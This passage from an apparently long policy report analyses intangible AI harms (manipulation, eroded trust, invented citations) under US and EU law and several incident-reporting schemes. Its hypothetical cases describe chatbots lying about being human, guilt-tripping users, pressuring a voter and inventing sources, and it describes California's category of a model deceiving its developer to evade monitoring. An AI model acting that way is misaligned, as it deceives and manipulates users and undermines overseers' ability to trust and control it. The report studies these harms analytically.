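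Manipulation fits the second element well. Under the 1980 statement, the agency can act when a seller "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", but not to second-guess consumers' choices. A false deadline is such an obstacle. The benefits of the practice are unlikely to outweigh the harm, because an assistant can be just as useful without false deadlines.

The first element, substantial injury, is the difficult one. It usually means loss of money or a risk to health or safety. The FTC's reluctance to count emotional harm also comes from the statement, under which "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC did not want to ban advertisements merely because they offended some viewers' tastes. It allowed an exception only for extreme cases in which someone could clearly demonstrate tangible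 injury. The voter has suffered none of these injuries.

A case about goodbye messages would have to rely on lost time. If the "one more thing" reply takes 82 seconds of each user's time, a million such replies take up about 22,700 hours, and the FTC could treat that total as substantial. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court considered the time and trouble it took people to recover money taken from them with fraudulent checks. But those people had first lost money, and a company would point out that its users could have closed the app at any moment.

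The FTC has a stronger case when manipulation leads to a payment. In 2022, Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million to settle allegations that confusing button layouts had tricked players into unwanted purchases. A companion app that used guilt to stop people from canceling a subscription would raise a similar issue. The FTC also alleged that Epic had acted unfairly by turning on live voice and text chat by default, which exposed children and teenagers to bullying and harassment. The agency is therefore willing to treat some psychological harm as substantial, but because Epic settled, no court ruled on that view.

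### Whether to drop the harm requirement

The voter's case fails under both laws for lack of harm, even if the transcript clearly shows what the assistant did. The law could stop requiring harm where there is manipulation. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would partly do this by listing "distortion of a person's behavior" as a harm.

The argument for dropping the harm requirement starts from the claim that manipulation wrongs people whatever its results. If so, a law that requires a bad result protects people's money and health but not their ability to decide for themselves. The requirement also favors the most skillful manipulators, because a user angered by a clumsy guilt trip can testify about it, while a user who was successfully manipulated into changing his vote may be satisfied with his choice. And a transcript can prove manipulation without anyone working out how the user would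 otherwise have voted.

The main objection is that such a law would cover far too much. Car advertisements rely on glamour, therapists work on their patients' emotions, and friends say they will be hurt if someone skips their wedding. How serious this problem is depends on the definition. If manipulation has to be hidden, the law would not cover the friend, who acts openly, but it might cover a company that pays to have its soda appear in a film. Klenk's definition could cover both, as well as most parents of small children, but it was never meant as a list of things to ban.

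The AI Act's preamble addresses part of this objection. It says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy that the patient has agreed to, and should not treat common and legitimate advertising as manipulative in itself. Exceptions like these matter more without a harm requirement, because nothing else filters out trivial cases. But someone still has to decide which advertising is legitimate, and a company facing a fine of 7 percent of its turnover could reasonably complain that it had no way to know the answer in advance.

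Friendship is easier to distinguish from this kind of manipulation. A friend who says she will be hurt is usually telling the truth, and her own feelings are at stake. A company that uses a companion app to tell a user that the app exists only for them is making a claim it has no grounds for, in order to keep a customer. A law could prohibit such claims without restricting sincere appeals between people.

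This suggests banning specific practices instead of manipulation in general. A rule could forbid an assistant from inventing deadlines, or a companion app from claiming that a user's departure will hurt it. Enforcing either rule would not require proof of harm or a theory of autonomy, and a company could test its product against both before release. But companies can switch to techniques the rules do not mention. For example, the "one more thing" reply, which kept people in the conversation longest, does not have to contain a false statement, a threat or an appeal to guilt.

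## Loss of trust as a harm to many people

People use "erosion of trust" for three different effects. A user may stop trusting one service, as the woman in the companion case probably will once she learns that her chatbot lied. Many people may lose some trust in an institution such as a newspaper or a court. Or people may become worse at telling reliable from unreliable information, whatever their level of trust.

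These effects can occur separately. A student who catches an assistant inventing a source may stop using the assistant but trust libraries as much as before. The voter in the persuasion case has lost no trust, even in the assistant that misled him, although he would judge it more accurately if he had.

### When less trust is an improvement

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The assistants misrepresented news content in 45 percent of cases, according to a summary of the same title by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Yet in separate BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. If reading the study made those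 people more careful, they would trust AI less and be better off.

The harm occurs when trust stops matching reliability, so a fall in unwarranted trust is not a harm. In an invented example, a newspaper gets 95 percent of its claims right and an assistant gets 60 percent right. A reader's trust in each is the percentage of its claims she expects to be right, and her total error is the sum of the two gaps between her trust and the actual percentages.

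| | Newspaper | Assistant | Average trust | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are right | 95 | 60 | | |
| Her trust at first | 95 | 90 | 92.5 | 30 |
| Her trust after learning which source is weak | 95 | 60 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Her trust after becoming suspicious of both | 80 | 75 | 77.5 | 30 |

Her average trust falls by 15 points whether she learns which source is weak or becomes suspicious of both. In the first case she ends up judging both sources correctly, but in the second her total error is unchanged and the newspaper has lost trust it had earned. A survey that measures only how much people trust the news cannot distinguish these outcomes.

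Researchers can avoid the problem by testing whether people distinguish genuine from false news, as *Echoes of Doubt* does in studying lessons about generative AI. It also points out that people encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed, while public concern about it is relatively high. Some readers may therefore already be more suspicious than the evidence warrants.

### Two minutes for each of ten million users

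As long as users don't notice the invented sources, they trust the assistant too much and spend no extra time checking. Suppose a newspaper then exposes the problem, and each of the ten million users spends two extra minutes checking sources. Together they lose about 333,000 hours. At $30 an hour, the total loss is $10 million, but each user loses only $1. Nobody would file a report or hire a lawyer over two minutes, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* leaves out harms this diffuse.

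As in the companion case, whether anyone is worse off depends on the baseline. If the assistant saves each user ten minutes of searching, a user who spends two minutes checking its sources is eight minutes better off than with no assistant, but two minutes worse off than with an assistant that cites only real sources.

Some checking is worth doing anyway, so the calculation should include only the time that users spend because of the invented sources. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often, but only the detailed kind lowered their trust. This small study suggests that companies that are honest about using AI can cause extra checking too.

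The false sources also reduce the value of the true ones. If one in ten citations is invented and a reader cannot tell which, she should give each a 90 percent chance of being real, even though nine of them are. If she needs to be 95 percent sure of a source before relying on it for a medical decision, she will use none of the ten without checking them. If she checks them all at two minutes each, she will spend 18 of the 20 minutes confirming that real articles exist. The researchers who wrote the real articles also lose readers because of the citations the assistant invented.

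### Individual, collective and societal harm

Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) divides the harms of AI by whose interests they set back. Individual harm affects an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, who may not know each other. Societal harm sets back an interest of society as a whole, beyond the interests of individuals.

Her example is a facial recognition system that works badly for people of color. It harms each person it misidentifies, and the sum of those harms is a collective harm. But everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is a societal harm.

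By this division, the 333,000 hours are a collective harm because they add up private losses. The societal harm would be damage to the shared body of knowledge. Suppose a medical review cites an article that the assistant invented, and other authors copy the reference. A patient whose doctor relies on those papers could receive worse treatment, even if neither the patient nor the doctor has ever used the assistant.

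Societal harm is a useful category because a lawsuit or a survey limited to the assistant's users would leave the patient out. A skeptic could reply that the patient is an individual too, so societal harm is only individual harm to people nobody has counted yet. Even if that is right, the category still helps to include those people.

Smuha also says that using personal data to manipulate voters can harm society beyond the people it targets. In the persuasion case, this kind of harm could occur even if the voter is no worse off. But one changed vote is unlikely to damage an election, so the argument needs evidence that the assistant treated many voters the same way.

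She identifies three reasons why lawsuits by individuals deal badly with such harms:

- **The knowledge gap problem:** people often don't know that a system has harmed them, and those who do know struggle to prove what caused the harm.
- **The threshold problem:** each person's harm may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge.
- **The egocentrism problem:** people may accept a practice because they gain from it personally, even if it harms others.

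All three occur in the invented-sources case. Most users never notice, those who notice have each lost about a dollar, and many would keep using a free assistant that is right nine times out of ten. Smuha adds that societal harm tends to appear late and to come from the conduct of many organizations. If five companies' assistants all invent sources, it may be impossible to tell which one made readers suspicious.

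### The liar's dividend

False content can also help people deny the truth. Chesney and Citron (2019), writing about realistic fake video and audio in *Deep Fakes*, called this the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that such fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one of them. The better the public understands the danger, the more believable the excuse becomes. Similarly, because chatbots can invent sources, a mayor whose critics cite a real but embarrassing article can suggest that a chatbot made it up.

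*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician's offensive remarks. Some then read a false denial the researchers had written for the politician. One version suggested that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

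Among people who read a written report, the two denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read a report without a denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial. Among people who watched video, only one of four comparisons showed a gain. This suggests that written evidence is easier to dismiss than video, the reverse of what one might expect from a theory about fake video.

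Other results make the effect look less serious:

- Claiming that the story was fake did not raise support significantly more than a plain denial, so politicians may have gained as much from lying before anyone had heard of deepfakes.
- In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain.
- Trust in the media did not fall compared with silence. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, but Schiff and colleagues think the apology may have raised it by confirming the story.

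The politicians were no longer active, and participants read each denial straight after the report, which may have made the denials more effective than they would be in real life. The last experiments also took place before most people had used a chatbot. The experiments show that false denials can work, but not whether language models have made them more effective.

### Measured effects and forecasts

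Trust in news has fallen to its lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. The University of Oxford reports that in the institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 37 percent trusted the news, and trust fell in 29 of the markets. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent. The survey does not show that either change caused the other, or whether people have become too suspicious or merely less naive.

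In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they ran with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two quizzes. One quiz asked them to identify AI-generated pictures, and they answered 28 percent of the questions correctly. The other asked where real news pictures were taken, and readers answered 88 percent correctly.

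The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered trust in news outlets and social media platforms by 0.05, though the fall was 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper. Measured in standard deviations, trust fell about as much for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* as for the tabloid *Bild*. This resembles the case of the reader who becomes suspicious of both her sources, although the effect was very small.

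But among readers whose behavior the researchers could track, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5 percent more often over the next three days. Five months later, they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to still be subscribers, which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and avoid noisy outlets, whose reports are likely to stray from the truth. AI fakes raise an outlet's noise by Δ, but a careful outlet can limit the increase to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose a careful newspaper starts with a noise level of 1 and a less careful rival with 3. If Δ is 4 and α is 0.25, the newspaper's noise rises to 2 and the rival's to 7. Readers have reason to trust the newspaper less, but its advantage over the rival has grown from 2 points to 5, so they have more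 reason to read it.

The model depends on readers knowing which outlet is careful. That is harder to know from an assistant's list of citations, where a real article and an invented one look the same. The experiment also involved pictures and a newspaper's loyal readers. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no lasting increase in concern.

Experiments with AI-written text also show limited effects. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), participants read an article about universal basic income, with or without a label saying that AI was involved. The label made the article seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

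Forecasts of lost trust are much more dramatic. The EBU's (2025) press release about its study of assistants quotes its media director's warning that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". The study measured the assistants' errors and did not track anyone's trust over time. In a BBC survey, 42 percent of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* gives the sample as 2,000 people. If respondents did as they said, a news source would lose trust because of another company's mistake, a clear case of trust failing to track reliability. But they were predicting their own reactions, and the German readers' behavior shows that lower trust need not mean a smaller audience.

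Claims about institutions are often forecasts too. *AI Deception* (2025), a research survey by a team led from Peking University, lists "institutional erosion" as one of its five levels of risk. Testing that prediction would require repeatedly measuring both how much people trust an institution and how well it performs.

### Who could complain

No single user has much reason to sue over the invented sources, so someone would have to act for all the users. US and European law offer several ways to do this.

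| Route | Who sues | What they must generally show | Difficulty with invented sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance (US) | Usually a state or local government | Unreasonable interference with a right common to the public | Courts may not recognize a public right to reliable sources |
| Consumer protection suit (US) | The FTC or a state attorney general | A deceptive or unfair practice | The company may have warned users about errors |
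| Class action (US) | A few users on behalf of the rest | A loss, and enough in common among the users | Each user lost about $1, and users saw different answers |
| Representative action (EU) | An approved consumer organization or public body | A breach of certain EU laws that harms consumers' collective interests | The company must have broken one of those laws |

Public nuisance looks like the closest legal match for societal harm, but courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2008, the Rhode Island Supreme Court rejected the state's nuisance claim against makers of lead paint, holding that a public right is more than the sum of many people's private rights. In 2017, a California appeals court allowed a similar claim against companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. Under the Rhode Island approach, a state could not rely on the 333,000 hours, because they are a sum of private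 losses. It would have to argue that the public has a common right to a reliable body of knowledge. Even the California decision is a weak precedent for an intangible harm, because lead paint poisons children.

A state attorney general has an easier task under consumer protection law, which does not require proof of each user's loss, but the penalty is hard to set. California seeks $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. If every user in the example counted as one violation, the penalty at that rate would be $25 billion, or 2,500 times what the users lost. Judges can choose a much lower figure.

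A class action is less promising. Some users saw invented sources and others did not, and a court would let them seek damages together only if it found that the questions they have in common outweigh these differences. Many companies' terms of service also require users to arbitrate disputes individually, and the US Supreme Court generally enforces such terms.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 avoids part of this problem. A consumer organization that asks a court to stop a company's practice does not have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless. If it seeks compensation for consumers, it still has to address their losses.

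One objection to all such claims is that they make courts decide political questions. US federal courts decline some cases because the Constitution leaves the issue to Congress or the president, or because judges have no workable standard for deciding it. In 2005, a federal judge dismissed a nuisance suit over power companies' carbon emissions on such grounds. An appeals court revived the suit, but the Supreme Court ended it in 2011, ruling that Congress had given the matter to the Environmental Protection Agency. Chesney and Citron similarly worry that under a general ban on deepfakes, officials would punish unpopular views while claiming to protect the truth.

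The objection is strong against a claim that a company has lowered trust in the press or the government. If the harm is trust that no longer matches reliability, the judge would first have to decide how much trust the press or the government deserves, which voters and politicians dispute. The objection is much weaker against a claim about invented sources, because anyone can check whether an article exists. A court could order the company to compare its model's past citations with library catalogs and tell users which ones were false.

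Smuha would rely less on lawsuits over harm. Her model is environmental law, under which officials must assess a project's likely effects before approving it, and people can challenge certain decisions without showing that they were personally harmed. Her proposed right to challenge decisions mainly concerns public authorities' use of AI, so it would not directly apply to a private company's assistant.

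Smuha's proposal for a public monitoring agency fits the invented sources better. The agency could regularly publish the share of each assistant's citations that are real and test how well people recognize false ones. Smuha concedes that societal interests are harder to measure than an oil spill, but she notes that existing indexes divide the rule of law into parts that researchers can assess. With the agency's figures, legislators could set a limit on invented sources before anyone had to prove a loss.

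## How incident-reporting schemes define harm

An agency like the one Smuha proposes would need a rule for deciding which events to record. Organizations that collect AI incidents already have such rules, but these rules differ on whether distress, manipulation or a false citation qualifies. Rules that oblige companies to report incidents cover far fewer intangible harms than rules that only help people sort published reports.

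### The OECD's shared vocabulary

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, wants governments to use the same terms for AI failures. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and laws. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

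- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights; or
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. Near misses are hazards.

The accompanying notes include many intangible harms in the list, although it looks mostly physical. Psychological harm falls under health. Hate speech, misinformation and damage to a person's reputation fall under rights. Damage to elections falls under infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and under communities elsewhere.

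The woman in the companion case therefore has a good claim to be the victim of an incident, because her distress is psychological and the definition of an ordinary incident sets no minimum severity. The notes mention psychological harms as well as harms to mental health, which suggests that she need not be ill, though a reviewer might object that being upset is not damage to health. Before she discovers the lie, a reviewer can record a hazard because distress could plausibly follow, without deciding whether an undiscovered lie is already a harm.

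The invented sources fit the definition less well. Misinformation counts when it relates to a breach of fundamental rights. A false statement that a named man committed a crime plausibly affects his rights, but an invented article about medieval bridges doesn't affect anyone's rights. The definition covers a series of events, so a reviewer could consider all the invented sources together, but she would still have to name a harm on the list. The best candidate is harm to communities.

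In the persuasion case, a reviewer could record a hazard if the assistant was likely to put the same pressure on other voters. Perset and Aranda mention manipulation of electoral preferences among the effects AI may amplify.

The OECD's definition can be this broad because it does not require any company to report anything. Perset and Aranda leave each government to decide which incidents and hazards to address and what makes an incident serious.

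### One archive, three tests

The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms or near-harms to people, property or the environment that implicate an AI system. An allegation is enough, so the editors do not need to settle whether the harm occurred. The database already includes cases in which lawyers filed briefs citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented.

The editors also call an event a "variant" if it repeats a known incident, with the same system and a similar harm. This category suits the invented sources, since one entry can stand for a pattern that affects millions of people. But the editors depend on what people publish and submit, so the voter's case would reach the archive only if someone else published the transcript.

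CSET applies a stricter test to the same archive, requiring a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behavior. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of the 82 incidents that CSET annotated in information and communication met its definition of AI harm, as did 19 of 35 in arts, entertainment and recreation. The counts alone do not show which of the four elements the other incidents lacked.

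CSET's annotators also record certain "special interest" intangible harms. One is differential treatment, meaning bias against a group with a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion. A companion app that lied only to its loneliest users would not qualify, because loneliness is not a protected characteristic. Of the 43 incidents involving race, 37 met the definition of AI harm.

CSET also asks whether an incident occurred in the entertainment industry, where people are less likely to expect truthful information. The company behind the companion chatbot might say that it sells entertainment. That defense would be reasonable if the woman had known she was playing a game with a machine, as a filmgoer knows she is watching actors, but the chatbot told her the opposite.

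MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse to the categories it took from CSET. The companion case clearly fits under psychological harm, and the invented sources under epistemic harm. A language model reads the reports of each incident and rates the incident in all 13 categories on a five-level scale from Negligible to Catastrophic.

The lowest level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A rating of Negligible for psychological harm could therefore mean that the woman was slightly upset, or that the reporter never asked how she felt. Treating the total as a count of mild distress would greatly overstate how often such distress was reported.

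Rating each incident separately also makes the result depend on how journalists happen to divide up the story. If a thousand news stories each describe one invented source, the model may give a thousand ratings of Negligible for epistemic harm, but the same facts could receive a single, much higher rating if one newspaper investigates and describes the whole pattern.

### The EU's serious-incident rule

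Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider is usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and the safety components of some regulated products. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms close to the OECD's:

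| Harm to | OECD: incident | OECD: serious incident | AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting certain rights | Serious violation or serious breach | Infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights |
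| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The AI Act leaves out harm to communities, the category where the OECD would put much of the damage to elections and public life. The Act also omits the word "serious" from its wording on rights, so it appears to cover even minor infringements.

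The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, rejects that reading. It would limit reporting to infringements that interfere significantly and on a large scale with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action. Its examples of reportable infringements are a hiring system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighborhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people.

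The Act calls the whole category "serious" incidents, which gives the Commission better support for requiring significance than for requiring scale. Under a scale requirement, a system that gravely violated one person's rights would go unreported. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the Act means and could disagree with the Commission.

The Commission's draft counts a psychological disease as a serious harm to health if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. The woman in the companion case is not ill, so she falls below this threshold. If she had become too depressed to work, she would meet it. The draft's list of serious harms to health is not exhaustive, and the draft advises assessors to consider scale, so distress among 100,000 users would make a stronger case for serious harm than hers alone.

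The rule on causes is broader, because it covers incidents that lead to harm indirectly, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. The same reasoning could cover harm to a patient whose doctor relied on a medical review containing an invented source, if the assistant were a high-risk system. Harm from users' unexpected errors does not count, but copying a citation without checking it is a predictable error.

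The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. If the company instructed its companion chatbot to claim to be human, the chatbot performed as planned, so the lie would not be an incident, although the same lie would be one if it were accidental. An authority could avoid this odd result, because the Act itself does not define "incident" and a hiring system that excludes candidates by ethnicity is no less serious if someone designed it to do so.

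Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it. They have 10 days if someone dies, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is also a "widespread infringement," a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The Commission lists the functioning of democratic institutions as one such interest. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. A campaign's chatbot that pressured voters across Europe might therefore trigger the two-day deadline, but a general assistant that pressured one voter would not.

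### When the EU duty begins

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* takes effect on August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the Act, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but it did not change Article 73's start date or the definition of a serious incident. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers can therefore argue that the duty to report is in force but does not yet apply to any high-risk systems.

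The European Commission also does not appear to have finalized its guidance. Public consultation on the draft ran until November 7, 2025, according to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

The July regulation also changed who receives some reports. If one company makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it, in most cases it will report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

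The postponement does not affect the separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, which has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. A company that let its companion chatbot pose as human in the EU would be breaking the law now but would have nothing to report under Article 73.

### Providers of general-purpose models

Article 55 imposes a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk," meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect society on a large scale. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's draft guidance does not cover it. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay," as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The firm adds that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of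 wrongdoing. This should make companies more willing to report, although it does not stop a plaintiff from using the facts in a report.

Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident but does not require a high-risk use. It can therefore cover a companion app or a general assistant if the underlying model is powerful enough. An incident then counts as serious if the harm is one the definition lists.

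Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code gives them 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health, which it says includes mental health. It also requires them to assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, which it describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior among large populations or important decision-makers. A provider that follows the code must therefore consider before release whether its model could sway many voters, but it has to report such manipulation only if one of the harms in Article 3(49) results.

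The companion case could qualify as an infringement of rights. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and one could argue that this obligation protects fundamental rights. Read literally, Article 3(49) would then cover a single breach. The Commission would probably require breaches to be large-scale here too, although its draft does not apply to Article 55. A practical obstacle is that the company that runs the app may not be the one that made the model.

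The best-known case so far is a security incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

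### California's threshold

By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, as Wei and Heim note. California followed in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. As enacted, it covers four situations:

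- Someone gains access to a model's parameters without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

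A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. No amount of distress meets this threshold. In the earlier example, the invented sources cost users $10 million in lost time. Even a $2 billion loss of this kind would not count, because lost time is not property damage.

The fourth situation shows that California's lawmakers will treat deception as an incident even if it injures nobody, because it may be a sign of something much worse. But only deceiving the developer counts. A model could trigger a report by misleading its developer's engineers about its safety controls, but not by telling a million users it was human.

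This is defensible for a law about disasters, because an emergency office that also had to read complaints about companion apps might overlook the report of a stolen model. But it means that an absence of reports under SB 53 is not evidence that chatbots aren't deceiving people.

### The three cases under each scheme

| Scheme | Companion case | Persuasion case | Invented-sources case |
|---|---|---|---|
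| OECD | Hazard at first, then an incident once she is distressed | Hazard if other voters are likely to face the same pressure | Incident only if it breaches rights or harms a community |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if someone publishes a report | Yes, if someone publishes the transcript and alleges harm | Yes, with repetitions as variants |
| CSET | Uncertain: the link is clear, but annotators may disagree about distress | Uncertain: the link to his vote is hard to show | Easiest where a particular user suffered harm |
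| MIT | Psychological harm, probably at a low level | Possibly epistemic harm | Epistemic harm, but one incident at a time |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No: a companion app is not normally high-risk, and she is not ill | No: the assistant's purpose is not to influence votes | No: a general assistant is not normally high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not, unless a single breach of rights is enough | Probably not for one voter | Only if it leads to a serious harm on the list |
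| SB 53 | No | No | No |

AI companies hold the conversations and could search them for cases where a model falsely claimed to be human, but the laws that apply to them would rarely require them to report what they found. Public archives would accept such a report, but without access to the conversations they have to wait for someone to notice the problem and write about it.

### Adding psychological harm and stopping there

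Safety engineers face the same question before a product is released, when they decide which harms to assess. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, propose adding psychological harm to the physical harms that engineers already consider, while leaving out "systemic" harm. By this they mean widespread damage to communities and social structures, such as discrimination, misinformation and the erosion of democratic norms. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

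1. Safety engineers try to keep the risk of harm at an acceptable level, and have traditionally considered only physical harm to people, property and the environment.
2. AI systems can also cause serious harm that is not physical.
3. A safety assessment should include such a harm only if engineers can identify, analyze and evaluate its risk, and if including it does not stretch "safety" to cover everything desirable.
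4. Psychological harm meets both conditions.
5. Systemic harm meets neither.
6. Safety assessments should therefore add psychological harm but not systemic harm.

The evidence for the second premise is uneven. Fearnley and colleagues cite a conversation in which Google's Gemini told a user to die, and tests in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 percent of prompts. These show harmful output but don't establish that a reader suffered. Another example is a prediction that doctors may burn out faster if an automated telephone assistant takes all the easy cases. Still, the premise requires only that AI systems can cause such harm, and research linking social media to depression and distress makes that plausible.

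For the fourth premise, Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including temporary frustration or sadness. They do not require a diagnosed illness, because that would not match what users experience. Their definition therefore covers the companion case, which the EU's draft guidance would exclude. To avoid classing every irritating product as unsafe, they use acceptable risk, which combines a harm's likelihood and severity, so a chatbot that often causes mild frustration could still be safe. They do not say how much distress is acceptable, which is the hardest decision.

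They suggest bow-tie analysis, which engineers already use for physical risks. The engineer puts an unwanted event in the middle of a diagram, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds measures that could interrupt each path. For the companion case, the event would be the chatbot's claim to be human. One cause might be an instruction to stay in character, and a test before release could catch it. One consequence is distress on discovering the truth, and correcting the claim quickly could reduce it.

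Fearnley and colleagues give two reasons for the fifth premise. The practical reason is that systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and economics, so testing a model's output cannot reveal them. The conceptual reason is that including them would make safety engineers responsible for nearly every social problem. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas's complaint that an international declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun." They also cite the journalist Reed Albergotti's comparison with the US workplace safety agency, which nobody expects to prevent discrimination.

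Fearnley and colleagues report that supporters of a broader definition of AI safety base their case on the harm AI is already doing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argued in 2023 that the definition should reflect the wide variety of harms that arise as AI becomes part of society. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in *Science* that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy. In their view, making AI safe includes protecting those values.

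The third premise is the weakest part of the case against them. If a harm is hard to measure, that may be a reason to develop better methods instead of leaving it out. Fearnley and colleagues note that engineers learned to assess environmental damage by working with outside experts, and they recommend doing the same for psychological harm. They would need to explain why that approach could not work for at least some systemic harms.

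Bow-tie analysis also works better for the invented sources than their argument suggests. The event is easy to define and test for, and an engineer can list its causes and add a check that each cited article exists. Only the right side of the diagram, which shows the long-term effects on public knowledge, is hard to complete. Engineers do not need to complete it to know that the check is worth adding if it takes little effort.

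Fearnley and colleagues assign systemic harms to "ethical AI," a broader field of which safety is one part, without denying that they matter. The label can determine whether anyone has to act, because companies often have safety teams, release tests and legal duties to report safety failures, while a commitment to ethics may involve none of these. Regulators also do not always follow this division. Discrimination is one of Fearnley and colleagues' examples of systemic harm, but it is also the Commission's main example of a rights infringement that companies should have to report.

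Their proposal would recognize the companion case but neither of the others, because the voter is content and most users never notice the invented sources. This exclusion is easier to defend for safety assessments than for incident reporting. An engineer assessing a model before release has to predict its effects, and nobody can confidently predict how an assistant will affect public knowledge in ten years. But incident archive staff can wait for the assistant to cite an article and then check whether the article exists.

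## Standing to sue in US federal courts

If the woman sues in a US federal court over the companion chatbot's lie, she has to show that she was injured before the judge will consider whether the company broke the law. Article III of the Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff needs a personal stake in the dispute, known as standing. She must show an injury in fact that the defendant probably caused and that a court could probably remedy. The injury has to be concrete (real, not abstract), particular to her, and either actual or imminent. For intangible harms, concreteness is usually the hardest of these to show.

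### From Spokeo to TransUnion

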